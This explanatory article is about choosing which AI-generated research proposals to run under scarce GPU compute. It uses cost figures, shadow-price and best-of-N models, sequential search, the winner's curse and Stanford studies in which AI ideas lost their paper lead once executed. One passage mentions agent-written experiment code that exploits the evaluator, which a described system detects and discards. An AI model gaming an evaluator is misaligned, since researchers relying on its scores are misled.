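# Choosing which AI-generated research ideas to run when experiment compute is scarce

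## What is research idea triage, and why is compute the limit?

Research idea triage means deciding which proposed experiments to run, which to test first using few resources, and which to drop. The term comes from emergency medicine, where staff sort patients because they cannot treat everyone at once. In machine learning, the scarce resource is compute, or time on specialised chips. To find out whether an idea improves a model, researchers usually have to train one model with the idea and one without it and compare the two, which can take anything from an hour to several months. Language models now write proposals, meaning descriptions of experiments or projects that nobody has yet run, much faster than any laboratory can test them.

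The chips are mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs, and researchers count their use in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one chip reserved for one hour, whether it computes or sits idle, so a job that reserves four chips for nineteen hours uses 76. According to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), an hour in late November 2026 cost $2.95 on Nvidia's H100, $6.88 on the H200 and $9.52 on the newer B200. A thousand GPU-hours might be one chip running for six weeks or a thousand chips running for an hour. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) point out in *TasteVal* that these are not interchangeable, because over six weeks a team can use each result to design the next experiment, while in a single hour it can only try more things at once.

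Experiment compute is the chip time used to test ideas, rather than to train a model for release or answer users' requests.

### One idea from proposal to adoption

Muon is a convenient idea to follow because its history is public from first release to industrial use. It is an optimizer, the rule that adjusts a model's parameters (its internal numbers) after each batch of training text. Keller Jordan released it in 2024 for the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Figures for the compute used at each stage have to come from other projects.

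A proposal for a new optimizer might take a paragraph or several pages to cover what to change, why it should help, and what result would count as success. A person writing one spends time reading and thinking. Jaffe and Sherburn, who compared AI models with 24 human experts on research tasks, paid each expert for 4 to 16 hours of background reading before the first experiment. A model can draft a proposal in minutes. This requires inference, which means running a trained model, and developers sell it by the token, a fragment of a word. Drafting the proposal doesn't use the chips needed to test it.

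Then someone has to write and debug the code that puts the change into a training program. The AI company Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code its staff merged as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. People now mostly specify the work and review it.

A research idea first needs substantial chip time at the pilot run, a small version of the experiment that helps a team decide whether to run the full one. When the AI company Hugging Face built its language model SmolLM3, the team tested most design choices by training a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens of text, according to the *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025). The final model had 3 billion parameters and was trained on 11 trillion tokens. Training computation grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so one pilot took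 roughly one seven-hundredth of the computation of the final run. Together, though, test runs and debugging used more than 160,000 GPU-hours, more than half the compute of the final run, according to *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a summary of the team's own account, *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). The team writes in the playbook that published reports "only show what worked", which may be why such totals seldom appear in print.

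A full experiment needs enough scale and enough repeats to convince a sceptic. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of how much training data AI agents need, took about 61,000 H100-hours, or some $180,000 at the November price. That is seven years on a single chip. About half of the hours went on one set of 324 training runs. The set covered 18 settings at six points along a scale, with three runs from different random starts at each point. Pilots, calibration and failed runs took only about 1,000 hours. At this stage, people spend their time watching the runs and interpreting the results, and agents increasingly help with both.

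Adoption means building the change into the recipe for a model that people will use. Muon was adopted after a 2025 paper by the team behind the Chinese model Kimi. The explainer *Muon* describes that paper as the first rigorous large-scale validation. The project behind PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, lists Kimi-K2, with 1 trillion parameters, and GLM-5, with 744 billion, as production users of Muon. Deciding to adopt a change takes little chip time, but a mistake can spoil a very expensive training run. In an interview for Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, Ted Moskovitz, who leads the Science of Scaling team at Anthropic, said experiments that pass a cost-benefit test go to the people who plan the big runs, so that they can reduce uncertainty before committing the compute.

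### What it means for compute to bind

A constraint binds when loosening it would improve the outcome. Suppose a team has 1,000 GPU-hours a week and a typical pilot takes 50, so it can run twenty pilots a week. If its researchers write thirty proposals a week, ten go untested. If an agent adds another three thousand, the team can still run only twenty. The agent's proposals mainly add to the team's reading unless someone can recognise the better ones before running them and run those in place of worse ones among the twenty.

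Compute is not always the limit. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), an AI agent redesigned software for playing social dilemmas, games in which each player's interest conflicts with the group's. A batch of simulations took 15 to 30 seconds, and the largest expense was the research agent's tokens. A team in that position can try nearly everything the agent suggests.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested agents that write whole research papers, and one of its results complicates the claim that compute is the limit. The researchers reran eight topics, three times each, with the agent Codex on eight H100s instead of slower A6000 chips. The papers' average score from an automated reviewer fell from 4.51 to 4.26, and the study concluded that the limit was the agent's experiment design, not compute. The small fall means little, since the same study found that automated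 reviewers overrate agents' papers, but the lack of any gain is harder to dismiss. Faster chips do little for an agent that plans poor experiments, so compute is the limit only for a lab that already has more decent proposals than it can run.

### How the bottleneck moved

For such a lab, the cost of running an experiment has not fallen, but the cost of everything around it has fallen sharply. Jaffe and Sherburn's figures show this clearly because people and models had the same limit of 40 H100-hours per attempt. An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, including salary at $119 an hour, while an attempt by the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, cost $282. At the assumed price of $2.50 an hour, chip time accounted for at most $100 of each, which is about 1% of the expert's cost and about a third of the model's.

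The imbalance is larger when experiments need more compute. In *ComputeWise*, Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues (2026) asked Opus 5.5 to decide which of nine optimizers to adopt, using four simulated H100s that replayed recorded training runs at their original speed. The agent completed all 50 available runs and gave the right answer after 19.0 hours. Its tokens cost about $2, while the chip time would have cost about $520 at the paper's cloud price, or about $220 at EconoTimes' November figure.

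Most of that chip time was avoidable. Eight of the nine candidates were clearly going to fail the test by the end of their first half hour of training, and an engineer who stopped each one at that point would have finished in 4.0 hours. Across the benchmark's nine tasks, agents from several labs spent 52% of their GPU time on work needed for the answer and 22% on unneeded work, and left the GPUs idle for the other 26%. The benchmark includes only tasks on which agents wasted time, so these shares do not estimate waste in general. They do show that an agent can waste scarce GPU time even when its conclusion is correct.

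Anthropic and OpenAI describe the same shift in their own research. Anthropic writes that once Claude can run experiments, the question becomes which ones are worth running, because each one takes hardly any of a person's time but still uses compute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record that month, though OpenAI cautions that its compute had also grown. It calls compute a gating factor that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

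Inference can also become expensive when used in bulk. OpenAI's median researcher, ranked by agent use, was spending more than $600 a day on it at list prices, enough to rent an H100 for about 200 hours at the November rate. *Data Insights*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, put the doubling time of this spending at roughly a month in October 2026.

Meanwhile, chips became harder to get. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, and providers had sold out of on-demand capacity.

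### Free-standing projects and specific changes

Proposals come in two kinds, and treating them as one causes much confusion. A free-standing project poses a research question and sets out experiments to answer it, as the data-scaling study did. Experts judge whether the question was interesting and whether the results support the conclusion. A specific change alters code or a training recipe, and an automatic test called an evaluator, such as a benchmark or a timer, scores the result.

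Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) deals almost entirely with specific changes. For two weeks the company let two coding agents alter the optimizer, the training schedules, the initial settings and some other adjustable numbers to reach a fixed level of accuracy in fewer training steps. The agents made about 10,000 runs. Their best recipe took 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. Prime Intellect used chips that would otherwise have been idle, so the search displaced little other work. A lab that had to rent the same 14,000 H200-hours in November would have paid about $96,000.

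*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) falls somewhere between the two kinds. Its agent worked through a programme of changes to a model's design for about ten weeks, keeping the hypotheses that survived testing and reverting the rest. The cost of a single trial differs widely across these examples:

| Work | Runs | GPU-hours | GPU-hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|
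| Speedrun search (Prime Intellect) | about 10,000 | about 14,000 | 1.4 |
| Choice among nine optimizers (Pakhomov and colleagues) | 50 | 76 | 1.5 |
| Ten-week design programme (*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research*) | about 150 | about 2,400 | 16 |
| Main experiments of the data-scaling study (*How Data Scales*) | 324 | about 32,000 | 99 |

The cheaper a trial is, the lower the hit rate a team can accept, where the hit rate is the share of executed proposals that produce an improvement worth keeping. At around $10 a run, a search can succeed with a very low hit rate because the evaluator picks out the few winners afterwards. Nobody can run ten thousand projects at $180,000 each, so at that price teams have to choose mostly in advance, based on the written proposals. A good record in the speedrun is weak evidence that an agent's proposals would pass that selection.

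The evaluator also guides the search, and models seem to rely on it. Jaffe and Sherburn measure a model by its compute multiplier, which is the chip time the best human attempt needed to reach a given score divided by the chip time the model needed. When they withheld the scoring method from the models on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop is not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the second figure understates the model's relative performance because the human experts could see the score. Still, a free-standing project rarely comes with a score.

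People can sometimes turn an open research question into a task that can be scored. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and measured success as the share of a performance gap they closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, for roughly $18,000 in compute. But the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, so the result doesn't show how well the agents would have chosen the project.

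### Taste, takeoff and the question for a lab

Research taste is skill at choosing which problems and experiments to pursue. Strategic taste is about which problem to work on, and tactical taste is about which experiment to run next once the problem is fixed. Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark measures only tactical taste. Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 on it (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it reached the weaker of the two final scores with less than half the chip time that the best human attempts needed. Anthropic still counts choosing the problem among the advantages of its human researchers.

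The choice of which ideas to run matters beyond laboratory budgets because it can affect what forecasters call takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI capability grows once AI does most AI research. In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates through better algorithms alone, while the stock of chips stays fixed. Every new algorithm must then be tested on the same limited supply of experiment compute, so progress depends heavily on which ideas are chosen for testing.

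For now, people mostly decide which ideas to run. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of an AI lab into six categories: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. OpenAI sorted its coding agents' output by the same scheme and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of it. Its staff set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, while agents produce more candidates than anyone can test. When should a lab give its next block of compute to an AI's idea instead of a person's?

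## When is a proposal worth running?

A lab with a fixed stock of chips pays for each experiment by giving up another one. Suppose it has 1,000 GPU-hours for the week and four proposals that would need 1,600 between them. With invented figures, the choice might look like this:

| Proposal | Chance of success | Value if it succeeds | GPU-hours | Expected value per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate schedule | 50% | $6,000 | 100 | $30 |
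| New optimizer | 5% | $350,000 | 700 | $25 |
| New data filter | 20% | $20,000 | 200 | $20 |
| New attention design | 10% | $90,000 | 600 | $15 |

The lab gets the most for its 1,000 hours by running the first three. The optimizer earns its place despite a 5% chance of success. The attention design has more than twice the expected value of the data filter ($9,000 against $4,000) but loses to it, because it needs three times the compute. To make room for a fifth proposal, the lab would have to drop the data filter and give up $20 for every GPU-hour it took away. That $20 is the shadow price of compute, and it gives the rule for any newcomer:

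run the proposal if (chance of success × value) ÷ compute cost ≥ shadow price of compute

An AI's idea should be run before a person's whenever its ratio is higher. Who proposed an idea matters only as evidence about its chance of success and its value.

The shadow price of compute is what one more GPU-hour is worth to the lab, and it can be far higher than the rental price when providers have sold out. If the lab could rent as many H100s as it liked, it would keep adding experiments until the weakest was worth only the rental price, which was $2.95 an hour in November.

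Ranking by ratio can go wrong when single experiments take up much of the budget, since a 900-hour run leaves only 100 hours of a 1,000-hour week. The lab then has to compare combinations of experiments. The rule is also easier to apply to specific changes than to free-standing projects. A lab can estimate the value of a better optimizer from the training compute it would save, but the value of answering a research question remains a matter of judgement.

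Adding up expected values also assumes that the lab can use every success. A lab may be able to combine several improvements to a training recipe, but if it needs a single solution, it will use only the best one. *AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) formulates the second case as choosing which ideas to test within a budget so that the best score is as high as possible.

### Labour, reading and the lessons of failure

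Chip time is not the only cost, and a failed run is not always worthless. A fuller rule counts both:

(chance of success × value) + value of lessons − remaining labour and tokens ≥ compute cost × shadow price

The remaining labour is the work of coding, monitoring and interpreting the experiment. This sum excludes what the lab spent on writing and reading the proposal, because that money is gone whether or not the experiment runs.

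Those costs matter earlier, when the lab decides how many proposals to ask for. Reading a thousand proposals at six minutes each takes 100 hours. At the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assumed for experts, that costs $11,900, enough to rent about 4,000 H100-hours at the November price. A lab can have a model read the proposals for much less, but the model's judgement then limits how good the choice can be.

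A failed experiment is evidence against an idea only if it tested that idea. Choi and colleagues at Google Cloud AI Research built a system that checks this after every run. If the code tested something other than the proposal, the system rewrites the idea to match the code and records the score under the new description. If the code exploited the evaluator, the system discards the result, though the compute has already been used. It extracts lessons from valid runs, such as which implementation choices failed and why, and uses them to repair old ideas or write new ones. On ten test tasks, it beat the strongest rival system by 1.6 percentage points in one group of tasks and 4.9 in the other. The system also groups similar ideas and ranks them, so these margins do not isolate the effect of the lessons.

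### The best of ten against the best of a thousand

So far we have assumed that the chance of success is known. In practice, a lab has to estimate it from the written proposal, using a screen such as a panel of researchers, a model that scores proposals, or one person's hunch. Whether a large pool of mediocre ideas beats a small pool of better ones depends on how good the screen is.

Suppose the quality of proposals follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and so do the scores that the screen gives them. Let r be the screen's predictive validity, the correlation between a proposal's score and its quality once run. A proposal that scores one standard deviation (sd) above average then has an expected quality r standard deviations above average. If the lab screens N proposals, the top score will stand some distance above the average, and that distance grows with N. Call it m(N),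 the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. Then:

expected quality of the top-scoring proposal = mean + r × sd × m(N)

m(N) grows very slowly, from 1.54 for 10 proposals to 2.25 for 50 and 3.24 for 1,000. In *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014) calculate 3.85 for 10,000 draws and 4.86 for a million, so choosing from a million proposals takes the lab only about twice as far above the average as choosing from 50.

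In an illustrative case, 10 human ideas have a mean quality of 0 and 1,000 AI ideas have a mean of −0.5. Both groups have a standard deviation of 1, and every idea takes the same compute to run. If r is the correlation between how good an idea looks and how good it is, the best-looking human idea has an expected quality of 1.54r and the best-looking AI idea has −0.5 + 3.24r. The AI idea has the higher expected quality when r exceeds about 0.29.

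But a thousand AI proposals may repeat one another. If only 50 of them are distinct, m(N) falls to 2.25, and r has to exceed about 0.70.

| Predictive validity (r) | Best of 10 human ideas | Best of 1,000 AI ideas | Best of 50 distinct AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 1.44 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 1.23 | 2.09 | 1.30 |

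If the screen is useless (r = 0), the lab is picking at random, and no number of AI proposals makes up for their lower average. Whether a larger pool can make up for it under a moderately accurate screen depends on how much the proposals duplicate one another. Researchers have measured both screening accuracy and duplication in real pools of proposals, so the comparison can use real data.

A lab can put AI and human proposals in one queue and give the AI ones a handicap. Since the average AI idea here is 0.5 worse, an AI proposal has to score 0.5 ÷ r standard deviations further above the AI average than a human proposal scores above the human average. A lab with a less accurate screen should rely more on what it knows about the source, so the handicap rises from one standard deviation at r = 0.5 to two at r = 0.25.

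The result is also sensitive to the assumption that AI and human ideas vary equally in quality. If AI ideas varied less, with an sd of 0.7 instead of 1, the thousand of them would need an r of about 0.69, which is nearly the same penalty as losing 950 of them to duplication. A lab that runs only the best proposals gains more from an author who is erratic and occasionally brilliant than from one who is reliably decent.

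### A better screen or more candidates?

Drug companies have faced this choice for decades. In the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could synthesise in a year rose perhaps 800-fold, and machines made each one much cheaper to test. Yet between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs US regulators approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research halved about every nine years.

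Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, attribute the decline in drug research productivity to the early tests used to screen candidates. In their model, each candidate has a score on an early test, say in cells or mice, which correlates with its eventual outcome in people. A company takes forward the candidates that score above a cut-off, and the more candidates it can test, the higher it can set the cut-off. Over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 increased the share of real successes among the chosen candidates more than testing ten times as many did. When the correlation was very low, testing several orders of magnitude more candidates had almost no effect on that share.

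Several weak tests are a poor substitute for one good one. Scannell and Bosley took a case in which one candidate in ten is truly good and each test, applied to the starting set, would pass one in ten. With a single test whose correlation with the outcome was 0.9, finding each real success took 14 candidates. It took 33 with two tests at 0.7, and 70 with three at 0.6. Adding a second test can even lower the share of real successes if it correlates strongly with the first test and weakly with the outcome. This is a risk for a lab that checks one language model's scores against another's, since scores from models with similar training may correlate more with each other than with the results.

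The best-of-N formula supports the same conclusion. With 1,000 proposals and an r of 0.3, raising r to 0.4 adds 0.32 to the expected quality of the top one. Keeping r at 0.3 and generating 10,000 proposals adds only 0.18. A tenfold increase in proposals adds more than a 0.1 increase in r once r is above about 0.53.

Scannell and Bosley offer falling predictive validity only as a hypothesis about the history of drug research, and they concede that nobody in that field can measure it precisely. A machine learning lab is better placed to measure it because it learns how its experiments turned out within hours or months and can compare the results with the scores it gave beforehand. It also has to run a few low-scoring proposals to find out what its screen wrongly rejects.

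### Testing in sequence

The formula describes a single choice, but a lab can look at one result before deciding what to run next. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) gives the best order for a simple version of this problem. A searcher faces closed boxes, each with an unknown prize and a known fee for opening it. The searcher can stop at any point and keep only the largest prize found.

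The solution gives each box a reservation value, z. This is the size of a guaranteed prize that would leave the searcher indifferent between taking it and paying to open the box. If V is the unknown prize and delay costs nothing, z solves:

cost = E[max(V − z, 0)]

The right-hand side is the average amount by which the box's prize would exceed z, counting zero when the prize falls short. The searcher opens the box with the highest z, then the next highest, and stops when the best prize found so far exceeds the z of every closed box.

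Weitzman's example is a research department that could develop two technologies, alpha and omega, but will use at most one. Developing alpha costs 15 and saves either 100 or 55, with even odds. Developing omega costs 20 and saves 240 with a probability of 20%, and otherwise nothing. If delay costs nothing, the department should try omega first, because z is 140 for omega and 70 for alpha, even though alpha is cheaper, safer and better on average. Starting with omega yields 78 on average, against 75 for starting with alpha, because the department doesn't have to pay for alpha if omega succeeds and can still develop it if omega fails. When Weitzman also gave omega a longer development time and charged 10% interest per period, starting with omega was still better, by 56.3 to 55.9.

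Long shots should often go early, provided there is time to fall back on something safer. A lab can apply this rule by setting each experiment's fee to its GPU-hours times the shadow price of compute. If every success is worth the same, the rule ranks proposals by chance of success per GPU-hour, as the threshold rule does.

However, the rule fails when the searcher can open only some of the boxes. A department that can run only one project, for example, should choose alpha. The rule also fails when one result changes the odds on another, when several searches run in parallel, or when the searcher can abandon a project halfway. All of these conditions are normal in a machine learning lab. Weitzman expected something like the rule to hold in more realistic settings, though he admitted that this might be wishful thinking.

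Abandoning projects halfway is a particular strength of machine learning, because a partly trained model already gives a usable score. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, analyse a method that exploits this, successive halving. Suppose a lab has 16 candidate changes and 640 GPU-hours. It divides the hours equally among four rounds of 160:

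1. Train all 16 candidates for 10 hours each and drop the worse half.
2. Train the remaining 8 for another 20 hours each and drop the worse half.
3. Train the remaining 4 for another 40 hours each and drop the worse half.
4. Train the last 2 for another 80 hours each and keep the better one.

The winning candidate gets 150 hours of training. An even split of the budget would have given every candidate 40 hours, including those that were plainly failing after 10.

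The method works if early scores put the candidates in the right order. Jamieson and Talwalkar show that two candidates are certain to be in the right order once each one's score is within half the gap between their final scores of its own final value. Large differences therefore show up earlier than small ones. Nobody knows in advance how quickly a score will settle, so the lab can't be sure it has kept the best candidate, and the first round is likely to eliminate an idea that starts slowly but finishes well. In their experiments on choosing settings for standard learning algorithms, the method typically reached comparable accuracy about ten times faster than the usual alternatives.

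Successive halving suits specific changes because an evaluator can score them at any stage. A half-finished free-standing project may have nothing to score, so the lab has to use its judgement between stages to decide whether to continue it.

The lab can also choose between a few wide rounds and many narrow ones, which give it more chances to learn along the way. Choi and colleagues let their system vary the width as it goes. In their theoretical analysis, breadth helps most when many directions look plausible but few are good.

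### Rare large successes

Research may produce extreme values more often than a bell curve would. In *A/B Testing*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) examined about 1,505 experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing, each comparing versions of the site on different groups of users. The distribution of true effects had such a heavy tail that its variance appeared to be infinite. According to *The inequality of A/B testing*, which quotes a later version of the work, the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the historical gains.

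How a firm should divide its testing budget depends on where its gains come from. If most come from modest improvements, the firm should run a few large tests, because a small test is nearly worthless when its result will rarely be clear enough to change a decision. If most come from rare, huge successes (a distribution with heavy tails), a small test is enough to spot one, and the firm should run as many as it can. Azevedo and colleagues concluded that Bing was clearly in the second situation. They estimated that it could run 20% more experiments by abolishing the review that weeded out ideas before testing. According to *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026), the version of their paper published in 2020 also recommends many smaller tests when tails are heavy.

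Heavy tails also change the best-of-N comparison. Under a normal distribution, going from 10 draws to 1,000 roughly doubles the expected maximum. A Cauchy distribution is at the heavy end of the range estimated for Bing. Under it, the typical maximum grows nearly a hundredfold, because it rises almost in proportion to the number of draws, according to the expansion DasGupta and colleagues give. The 0.5 gap between the human and AI averages would then matter much less than whether AI proposals include the rare outliers at all. The best of a thousand competent AI variations on known methods could be worse than the best of ten human ideas if only the human ideas had the heavy tail.

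It is uncertain how far Bing's lesson applies to model training. The analysis treated users as the only scarce resource, and a test on fewer users is still valid, but a tiny training run may be a poor guide to a large one. Large effects may also become rarer as a product matures. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) cites the industry wisdom that most ideas have small effects on an optimized product, while big wins are common on a neglected one. The nanoGPT speedrun, where 10,000 runs produced a 2% gain, looks like an optimized product. The same paper warns that the average idea may get worse when a firm tests ten times as many, which would violate the assumption that the thousandth proposal comes from the same distribution as the tenth.

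### The winner's curse

The chosen proposal will usually disappoint anyone who took its score at face value, whichever pool wins. When a lab picks the highest of many noisy estimates, it tends to pick one that was too high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. *Optimizer's curse* quotes an example by James Smith and Robert Winkler in which three options are all worth zero and each is estimated with an error whose standard deviation is 1. The best-looking option will appear to be worth 0.85 on average. With 30 options, this overestimate grows to about 2, as *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* notes. With 1,000 it would be 3.24, since the average overestimate is m(N) again.

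The curse therefore inflates the top score more in a larger pool. In the worked example with r = 0.3, a lab that mistook scores for quality would rate the best AI idea at 2.74 and the best human idea at 1.54, although their expected qualities are nearly equal, at 0.47 and 0.46. Such a lab will fill its queue from whichever source proposes the most ideas.

The remedy is to move each estimate towards the average for its source, and to move it further when the screen is worse. Multiplying by r in the formula does this. Smith and Winkler used a more general version, hierarchical Bayesian analysis. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, mentions another paper with the same remedy, published a year after theirs.

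The winner's curse also applies after the experiments have run, because their results are noisy too. *Rewarding Noise* (2026) points out that in product testing, when total resources are fixed, running more tests leaves less data for each and makes every effect estimate noisier. A lab that has picked the best of several hundred short training runs should repeat that run with new random seeds before trusting the size of the gain.

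### Good writing and weak ideas

The formula also treats r as a constant, regardless of how many proposals arrive or who writes them. Fluent writing may make this assumption wrong. Readers tend to take a clear problem statement and a tidy experimental plan as signs of a careful researcher, which may well be right for human authors, but a language model can produce both for a weak idea.

*AlphaIdeaBench* (2026) scored research ideas from eight models out of 5. Seven of the eight averaged at least 4.5 for problem formulation and at least 4.2 for testability. None averaged above 3.4 for the novelty of the method. Testability scores can't help anyone choose between proposals when almost all of them score near the maximum.

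The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) concludes that models can produce ideas that look novel and well motivated, but often struggle to produce ideas that remain feasible, distinctive and impactful after execution. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) calls this problem an "ideation-viability gap" and suggests markets that would price proposals before anyone runs them. These papers are only indirect evidence that good writing distorts the screening of proposals, since poor execution or the winner's curse could also explain why ideas disappoint when tested.

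If fluency raised every AI score by the same amount, the lab could correct for it by comparing each proposal with the average for its source. Fluency that varies between proposals is harder to correct for, because it adds noise to the scores and lowers r. This problem could be worst when a lab enlarges its pool by having a model revise proposals until they score well, since the revisions may improve the score without improving the idea. If r fell from 0.4 to 0.3, a lab with 1,000 proposals would lose more than it could regain by generating ten times as many.

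## How do AI proposals compare with human ones, before and after they are carried out?

Two linked studies at Stanford University offer the most direct comparison. In the first, experts scored AI and human research ideas on paper. In the second, researchers carried out some of those ideas and new reviewers scored the results. The AI ideas scored higher in the first study, but their lead disappeared in the second. All the ideas were for free-standing projects in natural language processing (NLP), the field of getting computers to handle human language.

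### Scores on paper

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 NLP researchers for *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* Forty-nine wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas, with 24 doing both. The writers, mostly PhD students, spent 5.5 hours on average and received $300, plus $1,000 for each of the five top-scoring ideas. Every idea had to concern prompting, which means finding better ways to instruct a language model without retraining it. Si, Yang and Hashimoto chose this topic so that other people could later carry out the projects without much hardware.

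The AI ideas came from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024. For each topic the agent searched for related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas, discarded near-duplicates (which left about 5%) and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. Reviewers then scored 49 ideas in each of three conditions:

- **Human:** the ideas that the recruited researchers wrote.
- **AI:** the ideas that the agent ranked highest.
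- **AI with human reranking:** ideas that Chenglei Si, the study's first author, picked by hand from the agent's output. Seventeen of them also appeared in the AI condition.

AI and human writers might favour different topics, and reviewers might prefer some topics to others. To keep this from affecting the scores, the researchers offered seven topics, including factuality, coding and social bias, and matched each human idea with one from the agent on the same topic. All proposals followed one template, from a problem statement to a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote them all in a uniform style, and Si checked that the human ideas had kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing. The proposals still differed in length, averaging 1,186 words in the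 AI condition and 902 in the human one.

| Measure (1–10) | Human | AI | AI with human reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas' lead in novelty was statistically significant whether the researchers treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The ideas the agent itself ranked highest also scored above the human ideas on excitement, but that difference was not significant when each idea counted once. On feasibility, the AI ideas scored 0.27 lower than the human ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The study is good evidence that AI ideas are more novel, but not that they are less feasible, though people often cite it for both claims.

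The reviewers' overall scores also had little to do with feasibility, correlating at only 0.10 with it, compared with 0.85 for excitement and 0.73 for novelty. A lab that must pay for the experiment would presumably weigh these criteria differently. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate AI-written hypotheses based on puzzles in their own papers, and to say how willing they would be to pursue each one. How likely a hypothesis seemed to be true mattered about two and a half times as much to their willingness as its novelty did. These scientists worked mainly in biology and medicine and knew that an AI had written the hypotheses, so the contrast with the Stanford reviewers is only suggestive.

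In the first study, reviewers did not know who had written each proposal, and the AI and human proposals covered matching topics, so the difference in novelty scores must come from the ideas or from how the proposals presented them. Because the reviewers judged only proposals, the study can't show which ideas would work.

The study compared a fairly ordinary idea from each person with ideas an agent had selected from a large pool. Of the 49 human writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers ranked it in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on before. A lab's researchers usually propose projects they are willing to spend months on, and those might have scored higher.

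### The same ideas after a hundred hours of work

In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 recruited researchers carried out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ones. Each participant named some preferred topics and received a random idea within them, without being told whether a human or an AI wrote it. They had three months to write the code, run the experiments and report the results in a short paper of at least four pages. The work took 103 hours on average. Participants could change experimental details, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then wrote 181 blind reviews of the papers and code.

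Because the researchers assigned ideas at random, they could compare how the ideas turned out rather than the skill of people who had chosen ideas they liked. The next table gives average scores for the executed ideas on the four measures that both studies used.

| Measure (1–10) | Human, before | Human, after | Change | AI, before | AI, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
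| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

Before execution, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. Afterwards, the human ideas scored higher on all four, by 0.17 for novelty, 0.59 for excitement, 0.66 for effectiveness and 0.56 overall. None of these later differences was significant when each idea counted as one data point.

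Si and colleagues also repeated the comparison, treating each review as a separate data point. The human lead then became significant on excitement, effectiveness, the overall score and soundness (5.38 for human ideas against 4.73 for AI ideas), a measure of technical quality that only the second study used. Novelty still showed no significant difference. The analysis by idea is safer because four or five reviews of the same paper are not independent evidence about AI ideas in general.

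With only 43 projects, the study could easily have missed a real difference. If finished projects vary in quality about as much as the proposals did, a study of this size would detect a true half-point difference only about a quarter of the time. The human ideas may therefore have been better despite the non-significant result.

The significant finding is that scores dropped more for AI ideas than for human ideas on every measure. The AI ideas' overall score fell by 1.35 points more, which is the sum of their 0.79-point lead on paper and their 0.56-point deficit after execution. More than half of that 1.35-point difference is the loss of the early lead. The study is good evidence that the AI ideas lost their lead when carried out, but much weaker evidence that they made worse projects.

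Chance in the random selection of ideas may also explain part of the drop. Before execution, the 24 AI ideas had scored about half a point above the first study's AI average for effectiveness, while the 19 human ideas had scored 0.27 below its human average. If these differences arose because some reviewers were generous and others harsh, they would tend to disappear at the next review, whatever the experiments found. That could account for 0.7 or 0.8 points of the 1.83-point difference between the AI and human drops in effectiveness, leaving a difference of about a point.

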